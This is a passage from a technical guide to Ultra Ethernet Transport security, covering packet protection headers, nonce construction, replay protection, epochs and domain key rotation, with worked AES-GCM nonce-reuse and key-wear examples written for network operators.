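| Association number | 1 bit | Which of the domain's two keys applies |
| SDI | 24 bits | The secure domain |
| SSI (optional) | 32 bits | The sender's number within the domain |
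| Epoch | 16 bits | The epoch set by the domain manager |
| Packet counter | 48 bits | Goes up by one with every packet |

The header takes 12 bytes without an SSI and 16 with one. It has no field to announce what comes next, because a delivery header always follows. Over UDP, the whole packet looks like this with the recommended settings:

| Part | Size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| IP header | 20 bytes (IPv4) or 40 (IPv6) | Readable; the tag covers the addresses |
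| UDP header | 8 bytes | Readable; the tag covers it |
| Security header | 12 or 16 bytes | Readable; the tag covers it |
| Delivery header | 16 bytes for a request | Encrypted |
| Semantic header | Varies | Encrypted |
| Payload | Often 4,096 bytes | Encrypted |
| Tag | 16 bytes | Readable |

If UET runs directly over IP, the packet has no UDP header. Instead, a 4-byte entropy header, which switches use to choose a route, comes before the security header.

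Protection adds 28 bytes to a packet without an SSI and 32 bytes to one with an SSI. As a share of the payload, that is:

| Payload | Without SSI | With SSI |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 44% | 50% |
| 256 bytes | 11% | 12.5% |
| 1,024 bytes | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4,096 bytes | 0.7% | 0.8% |

In the GPT-3 example, a 50 MiB transfer takes 12,800 packets of 4,096 bytes, so protection with an SSI adds 400 KiB. The overhead matters much more to programs that exchange many short messages. All the parts must fit into a single packet, so a network that barely has room for a full unprotected payload needs a higher packet size limit or smaller payloads.

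The tag replaces a 4-byte checksum that UET can otherwise add to detect transmission errors. A single fabric-wide setting selects either the checksum (the default) or encryption. Unprotected services on a fabric set to encryption therefore have neither and depend on the Ethernet checksum that each link verifies.

### What stays readable

Two offsets in the key database determine which parts of the packet the adapter authenticates and encrypts. Both are measured from the start of the UET header in two-byte units. The authentication offset (Aoff) counts backwards to the first byte that the tag covers, and the cipher offset (Coff) counts forwards to the first byte that the adapter encrypts. Bytes before the Aoff point have no protection. Bytes between the two points are readable, but any change to them will be detected. The adapter both encrypts and authenticates everything from the Coff point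 to the end of the payload.

The consortium recommends a Coff that exposes only the security header. It also requires the tag to cover every field that the security scheme uses, so if the adapter derives a key from the source IP address, Aoff has to reach back at least that far. It doesn't list values, but they follow from the header sizes. For UET over UDP, with the tag covering everything from the source address onwards, they are:

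| Packet | Aoff | Coff |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4, no SSI | 8 (16 bytes) | 6 (12 bytes) |
| IPv4 with SSI | 8 (16 bytes) | 8 (16 bytes) |
| IPv6, no SSI | 20 (40 bytes) | 6 (12 bytes) |
| IPv6 with SSI | 20 (40 bytes) | 8 (16 bytes) |

Starting the covered range at the source address leaves out the IP fields that routers and switches change on the way, such as the hop limit and the congestion mark, because both versions of IP place these fields before the addresses. The UDP checksum is inside the covered range, so both adapters treat it as zero when they compute the tag.

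If an operator who uses SSIs sets Aoff to zero, assuming the addresses no longer matter, the tag will not cover the destination address. An attacker could then change that address and redirect a packet to another member of the domain, where it would pass the tag check.

Even with the recommended settings, an eavesdropper can read the domain number, the sender's identifier, the epoch and the packet counter. The counter shows how many packets the sender has protected in this epoch, so an eavesdropper who reads it twice, a second apart, can calculate the sender's packet rate, even if most of its packets take other routes.

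A larger Coff leaves more of each packet unencrypted. Hoefler and colleagues describe the choice of Coff as a trade-off between information leakage and network visibility. For example, if Coff also skips the 16-byte delivery header, both monitoring equipment and eavesdroppers can follow sequence numbers and locate losses.

Each adapter takes the offsets from its own database, not from the packet, so if two members have different values, every packet between them fails its tag check. The values also differ between IPv4 and IPv6 and between UDP and plain IP, which is one reason all members of a domain must use the same packet format.

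### Building the nonce

The first 32 of the nonce's 96 bits normally identify the sender, but what they contain depends on the packet:

| Packet | First part of the nonce | Last 64 bits | Permitted modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 or IPv6 with SSI | SSI | Epoch, counter | All |
| IPv4 without SSI | Source IP address | Epoch, counter | All |
| IPv6 without SSI | SDI | Epoch, counter | All except direct |

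With the address, epoch and counter from the test vector in the previous section, the nonce is

`0xC0A82A01 1DC0 74E500000023`

and after the XOR with the mask, the cipher receives `0x676EB32D3B70C9B8D5C20E2F`.

In the last row of the table, the 24-bit SDI, the epoch and the counter total only 88 bits, which is eight too few. Version 1.0 of the specification doesn't define where the missing bits go, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's release notes for version 1.0.3 list no change to this rule. Engineers who want to use IPv6 without SSIs should compare their result with the consortium's reference software.

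The sender must increase the counter for every packet it sends, including retransmissions. A retransmitted packet keeps its sequence number but gets a new counter value, and therefore a new nonce.

### Two endpoints with the same identifier

Suppose tenant A's domain 11 uses direct mode with SSIs, and a fault in the domain manager gives SSI 7 to two machines, X and Y. Both start at epoch 0 with their counters at 0, and both have the domain key. The nonce for each machine's first packet is

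`0x00000007 0000 000000000000`

The second packets also share a nonce, as does every later pair of packets with the same counter value, even if X and Y send them at different times. At the GPT-3 example's rate, X and Y would produce nearly ten million such pairs every second.

The training job runs normally. Every packet has a valid tag, and the receivers tell X and Y apart by their IP addresses, so no error counter goes up. An eavesdropper can easily find the pairs, since the SSI, epoch and counter are readable. The mask doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for both machines.

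XORing the two encrypted packets gives the attacker the XOR of their plaintexts. If X sent a block of zeros, the result for that block is Y's data in the clear. If the attacker knows or can guess other data X sent, as is often possible with transport headers, XORing that data with the result reveals what Y sent at the same position.

The damage to authentication is worse. AES-GCM divides the data that the tag covers into 16-byte blocks X₁ to Xₘ, the last of which records the lengths, and computes

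tag = X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H ⊕ S

H is the hash key, a secret value that depends only on the encryption key. S depends on the key and the nonce. The multiplication follows special rules that keep every result at 128 bits. If two packets of equal length have the same key and nonce, S is the same for both and cancels out:

tag ⊕ tag′ = (X₁ ⊕ X₁′)·Hᵐ ⊕ … ⊕ (Xₘ ⊕ Xₘ′)·H

The attacker can read every value in this equation except H. The equation is a polynomial in H with at most m solutions, where m is about 260 for a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. A second pair of packets is usually enough to identify the right solution.

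The cryptographer Antoine Joux pointed out that reusing a nonce reveals part of the secret key in this way, according to *A Note on the Influence of a Zero Length Nonce on GCM* (2026). An advisory cited in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), a study of vulnerability databases, calls this a "forbidden attack".

Knowing H lets the attacker forge packets, though it doesn't reveal the encryption key. For any packet encrypted under the same key, the attacker can calculate S from the visible tag, change the packet and compute a matching tag. Flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted data, so an attacker who knows the memory offset in a write request can change it, and the receiving adapter will write the data at the new offset. In direct mode, this works on packets from all 500 endpoints in the domain, although only two of them had the same identifier.

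In cluster mode, the attacker could read and forge only traffic from X and Y, because the other members have different packet keys. Automatic rekeying wouldn't end the problem, because both machines would move to the same new key and repeat their nonces under it.

Nonce reuse does less damage with some newer ciphers than with AES-GCM. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) describes a design for vehicle networks that uses one of these ciphers, Ascon. If two messages encrypted with Ascon share a nonce, someone who knows one message can decrypt the other only through the first block where they differ. UET defines no alternative to AES-GCM, so operators have to prevent nonce reuse.

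Implementation errors can cause reuse even if the identifiers are unique. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) warns that error handling, state resets or firmware bugs could make a device repeat a counter, and mentions practical attacks on WPA2 and TLS that exploited similar flaws. A restarted adapter therefore needs a new epoch unless it has saved its counter.

Operators can look for duplicate identifiers without decrypting packets, because the header fields are readable. A monitoring tool that samples packets can raise an alarm if the same SDI and SSI appear with two different source addresses.

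### Checks on arrival

The receiving adapter leaves the tag check until late, so it can reject many bad packets without using the cipher. Each check has its own counter. In the names below, XX stands for the number of the domain and PP for the number of the port:

| Step | What the adapter checks | Counter if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key database has an entry for the SDI | `ifPPInErroredPkts` |
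| 2 | The association number refers to an active key | `sdiXXInInvalidSa` |
| 3 | The packet format, the offsets and the SSI flag match the domain's settings | `sdiXXInInvalid` |
| 4 | The epoch is recent enough, if the operator has enabled this check | `sdiXXInLatePkts` |
| 5 | The tag is correct | `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` |
| 6 | The service accepts packets from this domain | `sdiXXInBindingFailurePkts` |

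Before step 1, the adapter reads the type field and lets unprotected packets bypass the security sublayer. Between steps 3 and 4, it selects the domain key or derives the packet key. If a packet passes step 5, the adapter increments `sdiXXInAuthPkts`, marks the packet as authenticated and sends it to the delivery sublayer. Step 6 verifies the binding, which prevents a packet from the monitoring domain from reaching the training service.

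Step 2 uses a two-bit setting. Under the consortium's rules, 01 accepts only packets with association number 1, and 10 accepts only those with association number 0. Software that assumes the lowest bit stands for association number 0 would reject all valid packets.

Anyone who can send packets to the adapter can raise the counters for steps 1 to 5 with a forged header, so a rising count doesn't prove that a member is faulty. A binding failure comes from a member of the domain or from a replayed packet, because the packet has already passed the tag check.

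The adapter must also limit attempts to forge a tag. If `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` exceeds a threshold, the adapter must drop all packets in that domain and notify the domain manager. An outsider can exploit this rule because the SDI and the association number are readable. The attacker can copy them into a stream of junk packets until the receiver drops all of the job's packets in that domain.

The consortium gives no default threshold, and a low one makes this attack easy. For a packet of 260 blocks, a forged tag has at most about a 2⁻¹²⁰ chance of success. With a threshold of 2⁴⁰, the total chance of a successful forgery would still be only 2⁻⁸⁰, and an attacker sending ten million packets per second would need 30 hours to reach the threshold. The count restarts whenever the domain key changes.

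If the database has no valid entry for a domain, the sender must drop the packet and increment `ifPPOutErroredPkts`. It must never send the data unencrypted.

### Replayed packets

An attacker who can't forge a packet can still record one and send it again. The copy has the right key, nonce and tag, so it passes the cryptographic checks. The receiver could compare packet counters, but packets arrive out of order and each sender uses one counter for all its destinations. It would have to remember which counter values it had seen from every member of the domain. UET instead leaves replay protection to the layers above the security sublayer, and the result depends on the delivery mode:

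| Delivery mode | What happens to a replayed packet | Who has to prevent replay |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ordered (ROD) | The receiver rejects the old sequence number | The transport |
| Reliable unordered (RUD) | The receiver has already recorded the sequence number and drops the copy | The transport |
| Reliable unordered for idempotent operations (RUDI) | The receiver carries out the operation again | The application |
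| Unreliable unordered (UUD) | The receiver delivers the packet again | The application |

ROD and RUD use packet delivery contexts, in which the receiver tracks sequence numbers. The sequence number is in the delivery header, which the tag covers, so an attacker can't give an old packet a new number.

RUDI has no context and keeps no record at the receiver, which makes it efficient for large numbers of reads and writes. It is only for idempotent operations, which give the same result if the receiver repeats them. Writing the same gradients to the same place twice in a row is harmless. But if an attacker records a write during one training step and replays it during the next, after the buffer has received new values, the old gradients overwrite the new ones and the adapter reports no error.

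The consortium says that replay protection at the transport layer isn't possible for RUDI. An application can include a value that never repeats in its messages and check it, but the receiving processor then has to inspect data that RDMA was supposed to deliver without involving it. The operator can also change keys more often, which shortens the time in which recorded packets can be replayed, or disable RUDI. The semantic sublayer chooses the delivery mode for each request, so operators should check whether their communication library uses RUDI before they rely on replay protection.

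UUD is a basic datagram service, and programs that use it must already handle lost and duplicated packets. But they may not be designed to handle a copy that arrives minutes later.

### Rejecting old epochs

Epoch-based rejection limits how long a recorded packet remains usable in any mode. The receiver drops a packet if

current epoch − packet's epoch > permitted age

where the subtraction allows for the 16-bit number wrapping round to zero. If the current epoch is 12 and the permitted age is 1, the receiver accepts packets from epochs 11 and 12 and rejects those from epoch 10.

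The check is coarse. If the domain manager advances the epoch every minute, a permitted age of 1 gives an attacker up to two minutes to replay a packet. A permitted age of 0 would shorten this to one minute, but the receiver would also reject genuine packets in transit when the epoch changed. In client-server mode, each new epoch requires new keys for all clients, so frequent changes create a lot of work. The feature is optional and works only if operators enable it.

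### Opening a context safely

Sequence numbers stop replay only while the receiver keeps a record of them, and it deletes that record when the context closes. The first packets of a context carry data and a flag used to request a new context. An attacker could save these packets and replay them after the context closes. The receiver would then open a new context and write the old data again.

UET therefore requires a secure starting number for every encrypted context. The consortium defines two methods.

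With `RANDOM_1RTT_START`, the receiver chooses the number:

1. The sender asks to open a context, with either an empty control packet or ordinary data numbered from 0.
2. The receiver reserves a context, drops any data and replies with a random starting number.
3. The sender starts again from that number.
4. The receiver opens the context when a packet with the right starting number arrives.

A replayed request contains an old starting number, so it almost never matches. In UET, the exchange takes one round trip, expected to last between 1 and 20 microseconds on an idle network. A sender that transmits data at 40 gigabytes per second during a 10-microsecond round trip has to resend 400 kilobytes. Sending an empty packet first avoids resending data, but the sender still waits one round trip.

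With `EXPECTED_0RTT_START`, the sender can usually begin at once. Each endpoint stores two numbers for each domain, which start at zero when it receives a new key. The starting number is for contexts that it opens itself, and the expected number is the lowest that it accepts from others. For example:

1. X opens a context to Y with starting number 0. Y expects at least 0 and accepts.
2. X sends 5,000 packets and closes the context.
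3. Y raises its expected number to 1, one more than the context's starting number, and returns the new value with the final acknowledgement.
4. X raises its own starting number to 1 for the next context.
5. An attacker replays X's opening packet. Its starting number is 0, so Y refuses it.

Every closed context has a starting number below Y's expected number, so Y can detect a replayed opening without keeping a record of each context. But Y has one expected number for the whole domain, not one for each peer. If Y has closed contexts with other machines and its expected number is now 50, a machine that starts at 0 has to wait a round trip for a new number.

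When Y refuses a starting number, it still reserves a context while it waits for the correct number. An attacker could replay many old openings to use up Y's contexts, so Y must release each context when a timer of at most 100 milliseconds expires. Y counts these events and by default reports an error after 1,024 of them.

Version 1.0 gives implementers conflicting rules for the refusal. Its general procedure includes the identifier of the newly reserved context, but its rules for encrypted contexts forbid a valid identifier because the sender would then treat the context as open. The description of how the two methods work together also swaps their names in one place. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's notes for version 1.0.3 mention neither problem. They list a new waiting time that fixes a different fault, in which a context closes and reopens after one of its opening packets seems to be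 lost.

### Old packets in a new context

The secure starting number protects the opening of a context but not necessarily the packets that follow. In the example above, the first context used sequence numbers 0 to about 5,000, and the second may start at 1. If X and Y give the second context the same identifiers as the first, an attacker can replay the old packet 3,000 shortly before the new packet 3,000 is due. Y would accept the copy because it has a valid tag, the right address and a sequence number that Y hasn't yet seen in this context. Y would later discard the genuine packet as a duplicate, as in the storage attacks on older RDMA.

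Random starting numbers make such an overlap unlikely after a short context. They help less after a long one, because a context that has carried two billion packets has used half of all the sequence numbers. The consortium lets both endpoints choose starting numbers above the minimum, and an adapter can avoid reusing context identifiers soon after closing. Buyers should ask vendors which of these measures their adapters use. Epoch-based rejection reduces the remaining risk, and a new domain key removes it for packets recorded earlier, once the receivers have deactivated the old key.

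The same problem would arise within a single context that lasted too long. Sequence numbers have 32 bits, so they repeat after about 4.3 billion packets, and an old packet could then pass for a new one. Encrypted contexts must therefore close before their sequence numbers repeat. The consortium's threat table sets the limit at 2³¹ minus 32K (2,147,450,880) packets, while its section on the life of a context sets it at 2³¹, and both limits are low enough to prevent a repeat.

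At the GPT-3 example's rate, a context that carried all of an adapter's traffic would reach the limit in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. A context that reaches the limit finishes the messages in progress and then closes. Unordered traffic can move to another context immediately, but ordered traffic has to wait until the old one has closed completely, so it may pause briefly. An operator can avoid the pause by setting `Limit_PSN_Range` to false, which lets contexts continue past the limit, but this removes the protection against repeated numbers. Automatic rekeying doesn't replace that protection, because the receiver derives the correct old key from the old packet's own counter.

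### Trimmed packets

When a congested switch trims a packet, it cuts off both the payload and the tag. Even if the tag remained, the receiver couldn't check it without the payload, because the tag depends on all the encrypted data.

The receiver can still decrypt the part of the packet that remains. AES-GCM encrypts each byte by combining it with one byte of the random-looking stream, so decrypting the beginning of a packet doesn't require the end. The readable security header contains everything needed to find the key and build the nonce. The receiver can then use the delivery header to identify which packet was lost.

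This works only if the switch keeps enough of the packet. For unencrypted UET over UDP, the consortium requires switches to keep at least 24 bytes after the IP header (8 for UDP and 16 for the delivery header). With encryption, the operator has to add 16 bytes for the security header, which makes 40. If the switches are still set to 24, a trimmed packet with an SSI may end where the delivery header should begin. The receiver would detect the loss but could not identify the missing packet.

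A trimmed packet carries a special value in the IP priority field. The receiver may drop it, and the sender must then detect the loss another way, such as by a timeout. Alternatively, the receiver may pass the headers to the delivery sublayer, marked as unauthenticated, and request a retransmission. The receiver must not count the packet as an authentication failure, because ordinary congestion could then push the counter over its threshold and shut down the domain.

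Anyone on the path can alter a trimmed packet unnoticed, so the consortium restricts what the receiver may do with one. The receiver must not use the packet to open a context, write data to memory or reject data that arrives later. It also must not react more strongly to the packet than it would to an ordinary loss. For example, if an attacker flips bits in the encrypted sequence number, the receiver may request a packet that it already has. The sender retransmits that packet with a new counter and a valid tag, and the receiver discards it as a duplicate.

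## Admitting members, changing keys and removing members

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium assigns the domain manager the task of deciding which adapters get the key. The manager can run separately or as part of the software that launches jobs. Adapters that have the key can protect packets on their own, but they need the manager again when a machine joins, restarts or leaves, and when a key has encrypted too many packets.

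### The domain manager's duties

| Stage | What the domain manager does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Chooses an unused SDI (never 0) and sets up the domain |
| Admission | Decides which endpoints may join and gives each one an SSI, unless the domain uses IP addresses as identifiers |
| Distribution | Supplies each endpoint with its key, the association number, the epoch and other settings |
| Operation | Advances the epoch and responds to warnings from adapters |
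| Key rotation | Moves all members to a new domain key |
| Removal | Excludes an endpoint |

Tenant A's domain 11, with 500 endpoints, might start like this:

1. The job scheduler chooses the machines and asks the manager for a domain.
2. The manager chooses SDI 11 and generates a random 256-bit key.
3. The manager verifies the identity of each endpoint and assigns the SSIs.
4. It sends each endpoint the key, association number 0 and epoch 0, along with the key derivation mode and the offsets.
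5. Once all 500 endpoints have confirmed that they are ready, it allows them to send.
6. Each endpoint gives its first protected packet the counter value 0. The receiver checks the tag and the starting number before it opens a delivery context.

The consortium doesn't prescribe the confirmation in step 5, but it requires the manager to ensure that every endpoint has current settings before any of them sends. One slow machine can therefore delay the whole job.

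Joining later is simpler. If the 100 machines of job A2 join while A1 is running, the manager gives them the current key and epoch. A1's adapters need no changes, because their key databases don't list the other members. However, the new machines can also decrypt earlier packets encrypted with the same key, if someone recorded them. To prevent this, the manager has to change the key before it admits the new machines.

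### What the specification leaves out

The consortium doesn't specify how the manager generates, delivers or refreshes keys, or how it authenticates an endpoint. It also leaves out attestation, in which an adapter proves that its hardware and firmware are genuine and unmodified. Implementers choose the protocol between the manager and the adapters.

These gaps matter because the rest of the design depends on keys reaching only the right adapters. Without endpoint authentication, an attacker could request a key by posing as a legitimate machine. Without attestation, the manager could give the key to an adapter whose altered firmware leaks it.

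Key delivery also has to withstand replay. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the 2007 standard for AES-GCM, requires strong assurance that nobody can substitute a previous key for the intended one. An attacker who doesn't know a key could still record the encrypted message that installs it and resend that message the next day. If the adapter accepts the message, it goes back to the old key, resets its counter and repeats the previous day's nonces.

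MACsec has a standard method for distributing group keys. Seaman (2025), in *MKA optimization for group CAs*, describes how the members of a group elect a key server, which distributes the data keys. Each member can verify the messages of all the others. UET has no such standard, so two vendors' adapters may encrypt packets the same way but need different software to receive their keys.

Public product descriptions mostly cover the adapter's side. Rambus, for example, sells a hardware design with a built-in key database, key management and statistics. That design stores and applies keys, but other software still has to control who gets them. The consortium says only that job launch services may take on the manager's role. A buyer should ask which program fills that role, how it authenticates adapters, and whether it supports every vendor's adapters in the cluster.

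### Restarts and lost counters

An adapter that loses power may lose its packet counter. If it restarted the counter from zero with the same key and epoch, it would repeat nonces. The consortium therefore lets an adapter resume only if it has preserved its counter or obtained a new epoch or key from the manager.

A new epoch resets the counter to zero without repeating a nonce. Suppose the endpoint with SSI 7 sends six billion packets in epoch 0 and then restarts. The manager gives it epoch 1, and before masking, its next nonce is

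`0x00000007 0001 000000000000`

This differs from every nonce it has used, because all the earlier ones contain epoch 0.

An adapter can avoid depending on the manager by saving its counter in permanent memory. NIST suggests storing a value that is always ahead of the current one. An adapter that sends 24 million packets per second and saves once a second could store its current count plus 50 million. After a power failure, it would resume from the stored value and skip at most 50 million of the 281 trillion available values.

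The manager also needs a permanent record of the epochs it has issued. If it restarts from an old backup and issues epoch 1 a second time, the adapter repeats its nonces even though the adapter is working correctly.

Replacement machines carry the same risk. When a machine fails, its replacement often takes over its IP address, and a domain without SSIs uses that address in the nonce or the key derivation. The replacement has never sent a packet, so its counter starts at zero. The manager has to give it a new epoch or change the key before it sends any packets. In a domain with SSIs, the manager can instead assign the replacement an SSI that no machine has used with the current key. This is also closer to NIST's rule that no two devices may share an identifier under one key.

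The manager can advance the epoch for the whole domain or for a single source. Changing it for one source is less work, since receivers read the epoch from each packet. But this can cause problems when adapters reject packets from old epochs, because the consortium's key database has one current epoch per domain, which the adapter uses both for sending and for checking incoming packets. If the permitted age is 1, a machine that has restarted three times and is in epoch 3 would reject all packets from the other machines, which are still in epoch 0. An operator who wants to reject old epochs should therefore advance the epoch for the whole domain at once.

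The epoch number has 16 bits and must not repeat under the same key, so a manager that advances it every minute has to change the domain key within 45 days.

### Why a key wears out

Even if nonces never repeat, a key can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data. AES-GCM produces each 16-byte block of its stream by encrypting a different input. Under one key, AES never gives two inputs the same output, so the blocks never repeat, whereas truly random blocks occasionally would. This difference becomes easier to detect as the stream gets longer. An attacker who knows some of the data can use the lack of repeats to rule out possible values for the rest.

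Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, give a limit on the attacker's advantage, which is roughly the chance of telling the encrypted data from random data:

advantage ≤ (s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Here q is the number of packets encrypted under the key, and s is the number of 16-byte blocks in them. Because of the square, doubling the traffic gives an attacker up to four times the advantage.

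According to the consortium, participants in UET's development agreed on a limit between 2²⁷ (134 million) and 2³⁴·⁵ (24 billion) packets per key, depending on whether the security model considers an attack on one particular key or on any of many keys. At 800 gigabits per second, with 4,096 bytes of data per packet, an adapter sends about 24.4 million packets per second. It reaches the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the upper one in about 17 minutes.

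The upper limit may come from confusing blocks with packets. TLS aims for an advantage below 2⁻⁶⁰, which in the formula allows s + q to reach 2³⁴·⁵, the same number as the consortium's packet limit. But s + q counts mostly blocks. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data adds 257 to the total, so the same target allows only about 94 million packets, or just under four seconds at full speed. Neither the specification nor Hoefler and colleagues, who repeat the range, show how the participants arrived at it, so the match could be a coincidence.

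### Many senders, one counter each

In direct mode, all members encrypt with the domain key, but each adapter counts only its own packets. Hoefler and colleagues define a key's lifetime as the number of packets encrypted with it, which would include packets from every member. But the consortium has each sender compare its own counter with the limit and doesn't explain how to add the counts together.

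If all 500 endpoints of domain 11 send at 800 gigabits per second, together they send 2²⁷ packets in 11 milliseconds and reach the upper limit of 2³⁴·⁵ in two seconds. Each adapter's own counter would take 17 minutes to reach that limit. By then the key would have encrypted 500 times as many packets as the limit allows, and the attacker's possible advantage would have grown by a factor of 500², or 250,000.

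Applying the formula from Günther and colleagues to packets with 4,096 bytes of data gives these bounds:

| Time at 800 Gb/s | Packets from each sender | Advantage with one sender | Advantage with 500 senders sharing a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 2²⁷ | 2⁻⁵⁹ | 2⁻⁴¹ |
| 17 minutes | 2³⁴·⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁴ | 2⁻²⁶ |
| 1 hour | 88 billion | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻²² |
| 1 day | 2.1 trillion | 2⁻³¹ | 2⁻¹³ |

These figures are worst cases, because training jobs pause to compute and the formula gives an upper limit on an attacker's advantage. An advantage of 2⁻²⁶, or about one in 70 million, refers to distinguishing the traffic from random data, not reading it. Exceeding the limit therefore reduces a safety margin, while a single repeated nonce can expose data immediately. An operator with limited time should make sure restarts are handled correctly before trying to change keys every few seconds.

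A direct-mode domain can comply with NIST's standard and still use its key for far too long. NIST normally allows at most 2³² encryptions under one key, counted across all devices, but it exempts systems that use only 96-bit nonces composed of a device identifier and a counter. UET's nonces have this form. For most applications, NIST considers 2⁶⁴ blocks per key a reasonable limit, which 500 senders at full speed would take about 67 days to reach. At that point, the formula above gives an advantage of one half, which is no useful guarantee.

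An operator could more realistically choose an acceptable advantage and schedule key changes to match than divide the limit by the number of senders. For domain 11, dividing the limit would allow each sender 49 million packets and require a new key every two seconds, which is hardly practical. A new key every hour would keep the advantage at about 2⁻²² for each key, even at full speed. The manager can also read `sdiXXOutAuthPkts`, the count of protected packets sent, from every adapter and add up the counts.

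### When the counter misleads

The packet counter can understate how much a direct-mode key has encrypted, because each new epoch resets the counter to zero but keeps the same key. If the manager advances the epoch every minute, an adapter sending at 800 gigabits per second never counts beyond 1.5 billion packets. With the limit set at 24 billion, it would never issue a warning, however long the key remained in use. The consortium suggests using this counter to track key use, so buyers should ask whether an adapter also keeps a total across epochs.

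In cluster mode, the same counter can stop an adapter too early, because it keeps rising when automatic rekeying changes the packet key. If the packet key changes every 2³² packets, an adapter with a limit of 2³⁴·⁵ would stop after 17 minutes, even though it had already changed its packet key five times. Operators who use automatic rekeying therefore need a much higher limit. At this speed, the 48-bit counter runs out after about 133 days, and the adapter must then drop its packets for the domain unless it has received a new key or epoch.

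Cluster mode does reduce wear. For systems that use many keys, Günther and colleagues require a different formula:

advantage ≤ (q + v) × L × B / 2¹²⁷

In this formula, q is the number of packets under all keys, v is the number of forgery attempts, L is the largest number of blocks in a packet, and B is the largest number of blocks encrypted under any one key. It assumes that a secret value masks the nonces, as in UET. With few forgery attempts, it gives these results for 17 minutes of traffic from 500 senders:

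| How the domain uses keys | Advantage at most |
|---|---|
| Direct mode, one key for everyone | 1 in 17 million |
| Cluster mode, new packet key every 2³² packets | 1 in 49 billion |
| Cluster mode, new packet key every 2²⁴ packets | 1 in 13 trillion |

The figure for direct mode is slightly worse than in the previous table because this formula is more cautious.

A shared key also gives attackers more chances to forge a tag. NIST recommends monitoring failed attempts for each key and limiting them if necessary, but each UET adapter counts only its own failures. In direct mode, an attacker could make as many failed attempts as the threshold allows at each of 500 receivers. With the threshold of 2⁴⁰ considered earlier, this would raise the chance of success from about 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻⁷¹, which is still negligible. An operator who sets a much higher threshold should include all receivers when calculating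 the chance of forgery.

A future cipher could relax these limits. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes a variant of GCM that works on 256-bit blocks and asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. At full speed, domain 11 would take 48 years to reach that number. NIST has not published a draft of the new standard.

### Changing the domain key

To replace a domain key, the manager uses the second key slot in each adapter's database and the association number that tells the two slots apart. The consortium requires every key derivation mode to support this procedure, called key rotation:

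1. The manager tells all members to move to the other association number. It supplies a new key, or instructions for obtaining or deriving one, and sets the epoch to 0.
2. Each adapter stores the new key in the free slot, selects it for sending and accepts packets under both keys.
3. Each adapter sends all further packets for the domain under the new key, with its counter starting from zero. Packets under the old key may still arrive.
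4. After a transition period, each adapter stops accepting the old key and clears its count of failed tag checks.

If domain 11 changes from key A to key B and later to key C, its adapters have these settings:

| Moment | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Sends with | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | A | Empty | A | A |
| Transition | A | B | B | A and B |
| After rotation | A, inactive | B | B | B |
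| Next transition | C | B | C | B and C |

A job can change keys without stopping. Each packet indicates which key it uses, so packets encrypted with the old and new keys can arrive in any order. If a packet encrypted with the old key is lost, the sender encrypts the retransmission with the new key.

However, members won't all finish step 2 at the same moment. If X switches to key B before Y has stored it, Y drops X's packets until it has the key. The manager can avoid this by having every adapter store and accept key B before telling any of them to send with it. The consortium lists these actions as a single step, but its example programming interface has separate calls for installing a key and for changing the other settings, so an adapter with a similar interface could support the safer order.

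The transition period must be shorter than the key's lifetime but long enough to cover packets in transit and any delay in reaching the slowest member. Packets usually take microseconds to arrive, so the delay in reaching that member matters more. Because there are only two slots, a third key can't go in until the adapter has retired the first. If the limit is 2²⁷ packets, the manager has 5.5 seconds to complete the process on all 500 machines.

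Adapters can warn the manager before they reach the limit. A warning at 90% leaves 100 seconds if the limit is 2³⁴·⁵, but about half a second if it is 2²⁷. An adapter that passes the limit drops all its outgoing packets for the domain and notifies the manager. The job then stalls until a new key or epoch arrives, although in direct mode only a new key fixes the overuse of the old one.

### One epoch and one mask for two keys

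The consortium's list of database fields contains two keys but only one current epoch. Each epoch belongs to a particular key, and the epoch resets to 0 during key rotation. An adapter that rejects old epochs may then compare the epochs of packets sent under the old key with the new key's epoch.

If the old key was in epoch 12 and the permitted age was 1, the adapter rejected packets from epoch 10. After the current epoch changes to 0, the calculated age of those packets is −10, so the adapter accepts them again until it retires the old key. An attacker could replay them during the transition in a delivery mode that has no replay protection of its own. An adapter that uses unsigned arithmetic would instead calculate an age of 65,526 and reject every old packet, including genuine ones in transit. Storing a separate epoch for each slot avoids both problems.

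In direct mode, the database also has only one nonce mask. Replacing it during rotation would make packets encrypted under the old key unreadable, while keeping it gives both keys the same mask. Nonces still don't repeat under either key, but the formula for many keys assumes random masks. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's release notes show that version 1.0.3's clarification of the mask also applies to the section on key rotation. Operators who use direct mode should therefore test a rotation under load and check for dropped packets.

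### When one machine misses the change

Suppose machine M in domain 11 is unreachable when the manager distributes key B. M keeps sending with key A. During the transition, the other machines still accept its packets, but they encrypt their acknowledgements with key B. M has no active key for key B's association number, so it drops the acknowledgements and increments `sdiXXInInvalidSa`.

M therefore treats its packets as lost and resends them. The other machines detect the duplicates. Once the transition ends, they also reject M's packets, and their own `sdiXXInInvalidSa` counters rise. Neither side sends an error message. The delivery contexts eventually time out, and the next allreduce that includes M can't finish, so the other 499 machines may have to wait.

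The consortium warns that a timeout in one domain may affect other domains if they share the same delivery context resources. The fault in domain 11 could therefore cause M's storage traffic in domain 30 to fail, even though M's keys for domain 30 are correct.

Missing two rotations is worse because the association number has only one bit, so key C uses the same number as key A. When M sends packets under key A, the number looks valid, but the other machines check the packets with key C and every tag check fails. M's retransmissions increase `sdiXXInAuthFailPkts` on the receiving machines. If the count exceeds the threshold on one of them, that adapter has to drop all packets in the domain, including those from healthy machines.

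The counters help an engineer tell these cases apart:

| Condition of M | Counter that rises on the other machines |
|---|---|
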